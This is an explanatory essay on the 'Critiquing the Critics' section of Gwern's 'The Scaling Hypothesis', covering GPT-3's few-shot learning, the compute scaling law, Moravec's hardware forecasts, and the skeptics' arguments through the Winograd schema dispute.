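# "Critiquing the Critics" in Gwern's "The Scaling Hypothesis"

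## GPT-3 and the essay that contains the section

"Critiquing the Critics" is the last section of the main text of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay on artificial intelligence that Gwern Branwen began in 2020. The section reviews a decade of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules). Gwern concludes that the experts who predicted deep learning would fail were wrong and seldom admitted it. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, prompted the section. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know what GPT-3 could do and why a graph of its errors persuaded some people that much stronger systems were coming.

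Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of a writer who publishes essays on AI, statistics, genetics and psychology at Gwern.net. Gwern had already used GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, to generate poetry and music. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the early discussion of GPT-3 in a post of 10 June 2020, available in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020). He drew mainly on comments by Gwern and by another blogger, nostalgebraist, who thought much less of GPT-3 than Gwern did.

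### What GPT-3 did

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Training repeatedly adjusts numbers inside the network, called parameters, to improve its predictions. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, which was a year older and had 1.5 billion.

Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They report that they kept GPT-2's architecture except for one change to its attention mechanism, the part that relates words in a passage to each other. They made the network bigger and trained it for longer on more text (mostly filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added).

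In 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labeled examples and so changing its parameters. Few-shot learning leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes some examples of the task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, then adds an unfinished one for the model to complete. For translation, the prompt might contain a few English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence alone. Brown and colleagues, and Gwern after them, also call this "meta-learning", because the network has learned during training how to pick up tasks.

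LAMBADA, one of their tests, shows the effect well. It is a set of passages with the last word missing, which the model has to supply. An ordinary language model can't tell that the answer must be exactly one word long, so it assigns some probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues put a few fill-in-the-blank examples before the question, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. The best earlier result was 68.0%. The same examples *lowered* the accuracy of the smallest model in the study by almost 20%. The ability to benefit from examples had come with size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores also rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

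GPT-3's ability to learn from prompts surprised people because nobody had built a mechanism for it, and the model's only training task was to predict text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on such models found it remarkable that the new abilities emerged "merely from scaling" the model and its data. Gwern had not expected this either. The results of several models of intermediate size had suggested to Gwern that the gains were tailing off, and that increases beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

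But the results were uneven. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 reached 29.9% with examples in the prompt, far above GPT-2's 4% but below the 36.6% of a much smaller fine-tuned model. It also did badly at comparing two sentences, such as judging whether one implies the other. Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot learning means working out a new task from the examples or only recognizing a task the model had met many times in its training text. They suspected that the answer varied by task, since a puzzle with invented words probably requires learning something new, whereas the ability to translate must come from training.

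### The scaling law

Besides reporting test scores, Brown and colleagues plotted their models' loss against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training. A language model's loss is its average prediction error, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the text that actually came next. The plot covered the eight models they trained, from 125 million parameters to the full 175 billion, plus six very small ones. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that loss and compute are related by a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The new models extended that line to about a hundred times more compute, with only a slight departure from it.

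Gwern uses the fitted formula from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73. For a model with a thousand times the compute, C is 3,640,000, which gives about 0.484 when raised to the same power, and a loss of about 1.24.

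The exponent is small, so the loss falls steadily but slowly as compute grows. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10%, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 28%. Halving GPT-3's loss would take roughly two million times its compute. Gwern makes this calculation in a footnote, guessing that a human reader's error would be about half of GPT-3's. He compares the cost to what the United States spent on invading Iraq, and calls the extrapolation irresponsible. But smaller increases looked affordable. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and it used only about twice the compute estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

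Gwern's comparison of GPT-3's loss with GPT-2's needs correcting. Gwern writes that the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but 3.3 is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while OpenAI's scaling papers normally use natural logarithms. If the formula follows that convention, GPT-2's loss on the same scale was about 2.3, and the drop was about a quarter. Gwern asks what another 30% drop might bring, given how much GPT-3 gained from a drop of 50%. The correction helps this argument, because the next thousandfold increase should then reduce loss by at least as large a proportion as the drop that had just produced few-shot learning.

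The formula doesn't predict which abilities come with a given loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most text is easy to predict. Gwern's example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream because "she", or "he", likes sweet things. Any human reader notices the wrong pronoun at once, yet a model that always gets such pronouns right would beat one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, a difference that would hardly show on a graph. So nobody can tell from a predicted loss of 1.24 whether a model will do long division or keep track of who is dead in a story. In a series of questions and answers, Gwern responds to the question of what larger models would learn with "I don't know", and to the question of whether anyone does with "Not that I know of." As far as Gwern knew, no one had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers either, including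 the people who believed in scaling, although the closing section faults the experts for making no numerical predictions.

### The scaling hypothesis, strong and weak

The scaling hypothesis is a claim about intelligence, and it is much bolder than a scaling law, which is a fit to measurements of prediction error. In the strong form that Gwern gives it, researchers first need to find an architecture that, like the brain, can be applied in much the same way to almost any problem. They can then simply train larger and larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it eventually becomes the easiest way to do well on everything the data contains. On this view, a powerful network is a weak one scaled up, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

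Gwern links falling loss to growing intelligence by considering what a model still has to learn as it trains, using rough figures in bits per character. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces that to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. The model then learns associations between words, followed by grammar, and somewhere between 1 and 2 bits its output sounds human for a few sentences. Humans need about 0.7 bits. At this stage the model has learned the easy regularities, and its remaining errors are of a different kind, such as ice cream that melts in the freezer, a character who dies and then speaks, or an essay that never reaches its conclusion. Removing those errors would seem to require something like an understanding of causes and of other people's minds.

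The argument is ingenious, but Gwern admits to never having found it convincing by itself. A perfect predictor of human text would have to be intelligent, but real training might never get near one. It might require more text than exists, the network might go on absorbing trivia forever, or the architecture might be unable to represent abstractions at all. GPT-3 itself persuaded Gwern, because its loss kept falling and it developed an unplanned ability. Gwern had been highly skeptical of the scaling hypothesis when first interested in AI in 2004, because it seemed like numerology, but now wrote of its advocates, "I was wrong and they were right."

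Gwern ascribes the weaker view to DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google. According to Gwern, DeepMind's researchers also thought that scale mattered and that no magical ingredient separates a human mind from a rat's. But they expected general intelligence to need a number of distinct algorithms, for functions such as memory, planning and exploration, which people would have to invent one at a time with the brain as a guide. Large computers would help researchers find those algorithms, and each algorithm could be scaled up once found. The two views differ on how much is left to invent. A simple method should keep gaining new abilities as it grows if the strong hypothesis is right, but should stall until somebody supplies the next component if the weak one is.

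Gwern offers this as an outsider's reading of DeepMind, qualified with "as far as I can tell". In a footnote, Gwern attributes the view mainly to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's head, and is uncertain about the views of another co-founder, Shane Legg. Gwern describes OpenAI as the company that staked its future on the strong hypothesis, and names Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the believers there. Both men co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which supplied Gwern's best evidence but did not endorse the strong hypothesis in its purest form. Brown and colleagues write that scaling up pure text prediction "is likely to hit limits", and they suggest adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or images.

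In 2020 the strong hypothesis was a minority opinion. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) begins by observing that people now tend to think of scaling laws as obvious and "almost trivial", and sets out to show that they are harder in practice.

### The essay and its dates

Gwern starts from GPT-3's few-shot learning and asks how much further the scaling curves might continue. The essay then collects cases from across deep learning, including image recognition, games and robotics, where problems that plagued small networks faded in large ones. Gwern calls these the "blessings of scale". The essay next states the scaling hypothesis and presents the argument about text prediction. In "Prospects", Gwern considers which laboratories had the conviction to build something larger. "Critiquing the Critics" ends the main text, so Gwern completes the technical case before turning to the people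 who had judged deep learning. An appendix discusses whether models like GPT-3 are agents.

The essay began as Gwern's commentary on the GPT-3 paper in *May 2020 News* (Gwern 2020), an issue of Gwern.net's monthly newsletter, under the heading "On GPT-3: Meta-Learning, Scaling, Implications, And Deep Theory". The heading is still there, but the only text under it is now a note that the commentary has moved to the essay. The bibliography on Pablo Stafforini's website lists the essay as Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis*, dated 28 May 2020. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up of May 2022, the GPT-3 paper went online that same day, so the date probably marks when work on the essay started, not when it was finished. In *July 2020 News* (2020), Gwern reported having "considerably expanded" the essay.

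Some later additions are dated. A passage in "Prospects" reports that, as of 26 October 2020, no other comparable model had passed 17 billion parameters. A footnote from December 2020 notes that almost no researcher had publicly predicted what future models would or would not be able to do. An editor's note from 19 October 2025 answers "Roughly, yes" to the original text's question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race toward far larger systems trained on many kinds of data.

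None of these additions is in "Critiquing the Critics". Wording throughout the section points to 2020. It places 1998 "22 years ago", counts 28 years left in a fifty-year forecast made in 1998, and mentions "January to March of this year". The month is less certain because the newsletter text is gone. The section may have been part of the first commentary in late May or been added in the July expansion, and Gwern could have edited it later without marking the change.

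## The section's case against the experts

"Critiquing the Critics" opens with Gwern looking back over the ten years to 2020. By Gwern's account, everyone in the world who genuinely believed in deep learning in 2010 could have fit in a moderate-sized conference room, and three of them were founding DeepMind. A neural network of that time might have one or two million parameters and read handwritten digits. GPT-3 had roughly a hundred thousand times as many parameters. A student who began a doctorate out of excitement about ResNets, a design for very deep image-recognition networks, would still not have finished it by 2020.

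Gwern writes that no one saw this coming except a few "diehard connectionists", whom other AI researchers dismissed as fanatics. Connectionism is an old name for building AI out of simple neuron-like units. Gwern names five of these connectionists: Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher; Shane Legg of DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Gwern argues that anyone who listened to them could easily have predicted the decade.

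It is hard to know in advance who the right people are. If fifty forecasters each pick one of ten decades at random for a breakthrough, about five will pick the correct decade and seem afterwards to have had foresight. To show that Gwern's five were more than lucky, we have to look at their reasons, and the essay gives dated forecasts for only two of them. A footnote mentions that Legg expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) in about 2028. Nearly all the remaining support comes from Moravec.

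### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. He extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030.

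Gwern most admires Moravec's explanation of why AI had progressed so slowly. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers were short of money and kept using machines of about 1 MIPS, so the field "marked time", as Moravec put it. He expected supercomputers to approach the power of a brain much sooner than home computers, but he thought their owners would keep them for physical simulations, and AI would have to wait until that much power was cheap.

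This fits the start of the deep learning boom well. Gwern points to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which a graduate student trained on two graphics cards with a launch price of $500 each. In a footnote, Gwern retells a story from the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who as a graduate student in about 1981 ran a neural network overnight and for another day, saw no result and gave up. Gwern calculates that a 2020 graphics processor would have done the same arithmetic in under a millisecond.

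Moravec's paper also has a forecast that Gwern could have used but didn't. Moravec expected learned programs to replace hand-written ones as computers grew. Big computers "at the factory" would work through large training sets, and the makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies train and distribute AI models in much the same way today.

Other parts of Moravec's forecast fit less well. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for GPT-3 instead of waiting until it cost as little as a home computer. Moravec had thought nobody would do this. He also expected progress to come through robots, which would be as competent as lizards by about 2010, and he placed social interaction among the last human skills that machines would match. GPT-3 has no body and only predicts text. Moravec wasn't much of a connectionist either. In replies published with the paper, he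 wrote that methods "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much better for robots.

Those replies answered some good objections. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest, if computing power set the pace. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in so extreme a case. Hanson also noticed that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster machines might not fix. Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, recalled an earlier bet on speed, the Fifth Generation project. Its backers had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines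 would perform, but not much came of it.

Moravec's own dates had moved, too. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts that in 1974 he thought a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could get there in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying about 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the 1980s he raised the requirement to 10 trillion and moved the date to 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he settled on 100 trillion and about 2030. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described a system that might achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". The early forecasts assumed spending that never came, so events didn't strictly refute them. But Gwern quotes only the late forecast, and someone who listened to Moravec in 1978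 could easily have expected intelligent machines decades too early.

A passage from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collected under the title *Moore’s Law*, raises a further difficulty. In 2008, computers reached the power Moravec had projected for 2010, but no human-level AI appeared. Alexander gives two explanations. The first, from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is that training a program takes vastly more computation than running it, and Moravec had counted only the running. The second, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is that the reasoning was unsound from the start.

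Moravec does seem to have had a good reason to believe that a lack of cheap computing was holding AI back, so he wasn't just lucky. But that reason falls well short of making the decade "easily predicted". He was also less alone than Gwern suggests. Bostrom, who isn't on Gwern's list, also started from the brain's processing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

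### "Just" a lot of multiplications

Gwern next addresses people who dismiss a model as "just" something, such as billions of IF statements, a lot of multiplications or millions of memorized web pages. Gwern argues that any explanation of intelligence has to end in parts that aren't intelligent. If one of the parts were intelligent, its intelligence would still need explaining. So a successful AI must look unimpressive up close, and pointing at its unimpressive parts can't count against it.

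This works against the first two phrases, which describe what a model is made of, but not against the third, which is about how a model gets its answers. Researchers can investigate whether a model has merely memorized web pages by asking it questions that appear on no web page. In 2020 the answer was still partly open for GPT-3.

Gwern backs the argument with Moravec's remarks on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders, who knew that it examined 200 million positions a second, saw no intelligence in it, but Kasparov reported an "alien intelligence". Moravec predicted that the engineers who knew a machine's workings best would be the last to admit it had a mind. If he was right, expertise can be a handicap in judging AI, which would help explain how so many specialists went wrong. But Deep Blue is an awkward example because it could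 do nothing except play chess, and in a footnote to the same essay Gwern calls it "otherwise useless". Kasparov judged its chess well, but anyone who took his impression as a sign of general ability would have been badly misled.

### Genomics and the questions for the certain

Gwern uses genetics to show that experts in other fields have made the same mistake. Family and twin studies had suggested that genes account for much of the variation in traits such as height. In a genome-wide association study, researchers search many people's DNA for variants associated with a trait. The variants found in early studies explained only a small part of this genetic variation, and geneticists called the gap "missing heritability". Some critics concluded that the method had failed. Its defenders thought each variant had a tiny effect, so finding them would take far more participants. Larger studies later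 found such variants. Gwern's May 2020 newsletter lists one with more than 1.2 million participants that found 178 places in the genome associated with the risk of depression.

On this account, critics in both fields blamed the method for weak results when they should have blamed the small size of the study or network. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the geneticists had two things that AI researchers lacked. They had an independent estimate, from family studies, of how much there was to find, and they could use standard statistics to calculate how many people they would need to detect an effect of a given size. Nobody had a corresponding estimate of how much intelligence a network could get from predicting text. Gwern also chose a case where scaling up worked. Elsewhere, the essay mentions ITER, the international fusion project, as an example of big science that consumed more than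 5,000 times as much money and mostly failed.

The genetics passage leads to the section's most quoted line, "all honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!" Gwern doesn't expect the critics to be shamed, because people easily decide afterwards that they knew it all along. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern reported that many people had scoffed at GPT-3 at first, but that within half a year researchers were explaining how they had predicted it.

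Gwern then puts some questions, in a parenthesis, to anyone still certain that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the next few decades. Did they predict, in writing, anything like GPT-3? Is this how they would expect the decades before AI failed to look? What task, and what score on it, would change their minds? How would the world look different if these systems were not on a path to success?

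These questions are the most useful part of the section. Someone who puts the chance of something near zero is making a very strong claim and ought to be able to say what would count against it. Someone who puts the chance of AGI at 15% can answer much more easily, and Gwern isn't really addressing that person. The first question is a little unfair, since even the believers had made no such prediction in numbers. The last is hard for both sides. In its early years, a method that will succeed may look much the same as one that will stop gaining much from more scale in ten years, so a good answer has to include a prediction of what should happen next.

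### Authority without accountability

Gwern's main charge is that eminent, serious people were wrong about AI in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They said that the hype was excessive and might bring on an "AI winter" (a collapse of interest and funding), that the fashionable methods had fundamental flaws, and that brute force could not work. Gwern knows of few who have admitted their error or reflected on it.

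Gwern names the believers but does not name these experts or quote their statements. Gwern identifies only two doubters, both in footnotes. One is the computer scientist Jim Gray, who joked in 1999 that supercomputers should be showing intelligence "any day now" and took their failure to do so as a sign that something fundamental was missing. Gwern answers that nobody was running the right programs on them. The other is Gary Marcus, whom Gwern mentions in a single sentence about a commonsense test.

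Without names, a reader can't check how many experts forecast failure or how many of them later changed their minds. It is also hard to separate the forecasts that had failed by 2020 from those that could not have failed yet. Anyone who wrote in 2015 that neural networks were about to stall was wrong. But the hype could be excessive even if deep learning succeeded, and GPT-3 could not settle whether deep learning alone would ever lead to general intelligence.

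Gwern makes a better argument in a footnote to this paragraph, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle. Managers had treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, although damage on those flights showed that the equipment was not behaving as its designers expected. Feynman argued that such a surprise is a warning even when nothing terrible follows. Gwern applies this to the Chinese emperors and the Zulu king Shaka, who dismissed Western technology. They may have been right that it had little practical importance for them at the time, but they overlooked that they couldn't explain how it had become so good so fast, and therefore couldn't know that it wouldn't get much better. An expert whom GPT-3 surprised is in the same position, because the understanding of the field that led to the wrong expectation is a poor basis for saying what won't happen next.

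That applies to Gwern too, who had doubted scaling in 2004 and again shortly before GPT-3. Gwern at least admits this openly, which is what Gwern asks of the experts. But the admission also weakens the charge, because Gwern had read the scaling papers and still guessed wrong. This suggests a person could doubt scaling in early 2020 without being complacent or anxious to look respectable.

### What a tone of voice can tell you

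After criticizing what the experts said, Gwern criticizes how they said it, under the label "Phatic, not predictive". Phatic speech, such as a remark about the weather, keeps up social relations and carries little information. Gwern writes that the experts' tone sounds the same whether they are right or wrong.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that deep learning will stall within ten years, and then hears an expert calmly announce that it will. The listener's starting odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. To account for the expert's tone, the listener multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often experts sound calm when such a claim is true divided by how often they sound calm when it is false. If they sound calm 90% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 0.43 and the probability at 30%.

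The expert's tone is therefore no evidence of whether the expert is right, although people tend to trust a confident voice. It would count against the expert only if experts sounded calm more often when wrong than when right. If they sounded calm 60% of the time when right and 90% of the time when wrong, the ratio would be about 0.67, and the probability that the expert is right would fall to about 22%. Gwern offers no evidence of such a difference, and the premise that the tone is the same either way rules it out.

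The calculation covers only the expert's tone, so the listener has to judge any reasons the expert gives separately. In the abstract of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern makes the stronger claim that AI researchers' comments on risk are meaningless, because they would make the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis were true. In that case, the content of their statements would be as uninformative as the tone. The claim may be true, but it is about what researchers would have said if the facts had been different, and it needs more support than the observation that they sound alike.

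### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

Gwern gives two examples of the tone. One is "many statements in January to March of this year", which obviously refers to the first months of Covid-19. The other is Harrington (1940), *Don’t Worry—It Can’t Happen*, a *Scientific American* article that told readers they could stop worrying about a nuclear chain reaction and get some sleep. Britain had already begun its bomb project, and the bomb existed five years later.

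The title suits Gwern very well, but the article is more careful than its title. Jean Harrington, a staff writer at the magazine, was reporting an experiment by Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, who had put uranium in water and found that the chain reaction died out. She passed on the group's warning that this might hold only under the conditions of their experiment, but added that most scientists thought it very likely true in general. Those scientists were wrong. The reaction died out because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, and heavy water or very pure graphite would have kept it going.

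Anders Sandberg, who writes on catastrophic risks and was also one of Moravec's commentators in 1998, discusses the article in a post that borrows its title, *Don't Worry*. He thinks the mistake is common. Solid evidence that something fails under known conditions means little if engineers can change them, and in this case they could slow the neutrons down or use a different isotope. This diagnosis is more exact than Gwern's and doesn't depend on anyone's tone. It also applies to an expert who sees flaws in a small neural network and assumes that a large one will have them too.

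The eminent physicist Enrico Fermi also doubted that a chain reaction would work, but he put a figure on his doubt. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, he spoke of a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said 10 percent. In 1946, as Sandberg notes, physicists at Los Alamos examined the fear that a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. Collecting only the reassurances that failed makes even correct ones seem as mistaken as the 1940 article.

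### The litany

The section ends with sixteen short lines on "the voice of authority", in a style somewhere between a psalm and a parody of one. Nearly all of them begin with "The voice", and all but the first end in a parenthesis that undercuts what came before. The voice insists that people must not panic ("the chief of sins"). It has no model of the future, because having one would mean it didn't already know the future. It never changes its mind "(until it does)".

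Throughout the section, Gwern uses "respectable" and "sober" as insults and "fanatics" as praise. The litany goes further by describing a voice instead of people, which leaves nobody to reply or point out that they did once publish a forecast. The repetition also lumps together bad forecasting, vanity and secrecy, which are quite different faults. The lines about withheld source code and experiments on volunteers have no clear connection with deep learning, and probably refer to arguments about the pandemic.

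Several of Gwern's points would still make a decent checklist for judging an expert: whether the person gives numbers that could turn out wrong, considers how the new idea might succeed as well as how it might fail, and can say what fact would change their mind. Gwern's mockery of people who call drawing lines on graphs "rank numerology" is less convincing, since Gwern had once said much the same about scaling. Trend lines also can't show how much money a better model will earn, as a forecaster admits in a mock dialogue in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. Gwern ends by asking what tone of voice people use when discussing future possibilities, but the points about numbers and changing one's mind give a listener much more to go on.

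## The skeptics' case and the reception of the section

Before GPT-3, skeptics of deep learning had made three claims that "Critiquing the Critics" treats as one. Some said progress would soon slow down or stop. Some said bigger networks might keep improving but would never reason reliably without some other kind of mechanism. Others thought further gains would cost more than anyone could pay. GPT-3 was good evidence against an early stop, since its loss had fallen about as far as the scaling law predicted. It couldn't show whether a much larger model would be reliable, or whether anyone could afford one.

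### What the skeptics wrote

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had doubted deep learning in print since 2012, when he wrote in *The New Yorker* that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." His fullest critique before GPT-3, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018), lists ten problems, including that neural networks needed far more examples than people do, coped badly with situations unlike their training data, and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. He granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique.

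Most of that is about reliability, and GPT-3 did not refute it. But Marcus also wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and he warned that hype could bring on another AI winter. This is the kind of forecast Gwern has in mind, and it was a bad one. It was also too vague to test, since Marcus gave no date and no measure of progress. Strictly speaking, no result could contradict him, which is one of Gwern's complaints about the experts.

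In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in which he tested GPT-2 by typing the beginnings of short stories and letting the model finish them. In a story where six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 said there were now seventeen. In another, it said that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were "at my mom's house." Marcus took this as evidence that predicting words is different from understanding them, and urged the field to try other approaches. The errors were real, but he couldn't infer from them what a model a hundred times larger would do. OpenAI announced a model of that size four months later.

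Some of Marcus's GPT-2 questions tested whether the model could pick up a new idea on the spot. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post from late May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had a result on this ability but had hardly mentioned it. The researchers defined an invented word, "farduddle", as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used it correctly in a sentence. They tried six such words and counted all six as successes. Six trials prove little, but earlier language models had struggled with the task.

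Marcus returned to the subject in August 2020 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist also at New York University, in a *MIT Technology Review* article called *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice by mistake. GPT-3 had the person drink it and then wrote, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was fluent but "not a reliable interpreter of the world."

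A good objection to this way of testing, given in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is that generated text can show that a model knows something but can't show that it doesn't. GPT-3 learned to predict how a text would continue, and a story that dwells on an odd mixture in a glass might well continue with a poisoning. Summers-Stay made much the same point in the article itself, comparing the model to an improv actor who never breaks character. But if failures never count, no test could reveal a missing ability, and a person who needs a correct answer gains little from knowledge that appears only under the right prompt. Marcus and Davis were therefore justified in calling GPT-3 unreliable, but less justified in claiming in their subtitle that it had "no idea" what it was talking about.

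François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the programming library Keras, came closer to predicting a plateau. In December 2017 he wrote that the fields deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017. Marcus quoted the remark at the head of his 2018 paper. GPT-3 works with text, so it doesn't directly contradict Chollet's claim. Gwern's evidence from image recognition is more relevant. Larger image models kept getting better at other tasks even as they neared the ceiling on their original test, so a researcher who watched only that test's score would have seen a plateau. Many of the remaining "errors" on that test were mistakes in the labels.

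Chollet's more lasting argument is about what to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With enough data, a developer can train a system to do well at a known task, so by this definition a high score may reveal very little. Chollet offered the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of colored-grid puzzles that each have their own rule and give the solver only a few examples. GPT-3's results couldn't refute a definition, though its few-shot learning was at least a step toward what Chollet was asking for. The benchmark's organizers later reported that GPT-3 scored 0% on the puzzles. Gwern doesn't treat Chollet as an enemy here, and suggests that researchers might build similar tests to capture what ordinary benchmarks had missed in GPT-3.

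Some researchers were already worried about the rising cost of training in 2019. In July 2020, soon after GPT-3, Neil Thompson of MIT and three co-authors worked out the argument in detail in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They compared accuracy with computing power using results from 1,058 research papers in areas such as image classification and translation, then projected the relationship forward. They concluded that progress along current lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that the field would need far more efficient methods.

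Gwern cites the paper as an example of how not to study scaling. Thompson and his co-authors relied on whatever figures other researchers had reported, whose systems differed in much besides computing power. OpenAI had trained its own series of models under controlled conditions and got much tighter curves. Gwern adds that the paper doesn't mention OpenAI's work, and that the paper's estimates of the compute needed seem far too high.

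That is a fair criticism of the method, but progress is still expensive. Gwern himself extrapolated that closing the gap between GPT-3 and a human reader would have cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. The two sides differed mainly over the nearer steps and how fast prices would fall. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were possible for $10 million to $100 million. He also used an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months, which would bring the $10 trillion down to about $1 billion by 2038. Thompson and his co-authors had said that efficiency needed to improve, so they could accept much of this. GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which showed only that one more step had been affordable.

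### The Winograd dispute

Marcus appears only once in the section, in a footnote to "shame and humiliation to the critics!" The footnote is about Winograd schemas, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" would make "it" mean the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. In a 2012 paper, Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern explained that they had chosen sentences in which a program couldn't easily work out what the pronoun meant from statistics about text. Marcus recommended the test to readers of *The New Yorker* in 2013. The best program in a 2016 competition scored 58%.

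Gwern writes in a footnote that rising scores on WinoGrande, a larger and harder set of such problems, had begun to make people "like Gary Marcus" nervous. He says they were therefore preparing excuses for why the schemas had never been good measures of common sense, because intelligence "is whatever AI can't do yet."

But the people who made WinoGrande had raised these doubts before GPT-3. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI noted that language models had reached about 90% on the original schemas, and asked whether the models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental cues in the wording. To find out, they collected about 44,000 new problems and filtered out those that a model could guess from such cues. The best model scored 79.1%, against 94.0% for people. If doubting a test once machines pass it is an excuse, the same criticism applies to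 the work that produced WinoGrande.

In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, Marcus and Davis, with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Morgenstern, had already published *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, which describes the systems that had reached those high scores. In 2022 the same five people published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which states that fine-tuned language models had passed 90% by 2019 and discusses what the result had taught researchers about using a substitute task to assess intelligence.

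So Gwern predicted the direction of their argument quite well. "Excuses" is unfair, since they acknowledged the defeat in their title, but the defeat did weaken their case. Davis had helped design the test to resist statistical learning from text, and models trained that way passed it. Either the models had picked up some common sense, or the skeptics had misjudged what required it.

Gwern also made a prediction that can be checked. Looking at the graphs in the GPT-3 paper, Gwern guessed that WinoGrande and many similar benchmarks "would fall by 10t parameters", meaning 10 trillion. These are some of the scores that followed:

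| System | Year | Parameters | Method | WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | No examples | 70.2% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Few-shot | 77.7% |
| T5 | 2020 | 11 billion | Fine-tuned | 84.6% |
| ST-MoE | 2022 | 269 billion | Fine-tuned | 96.1% |
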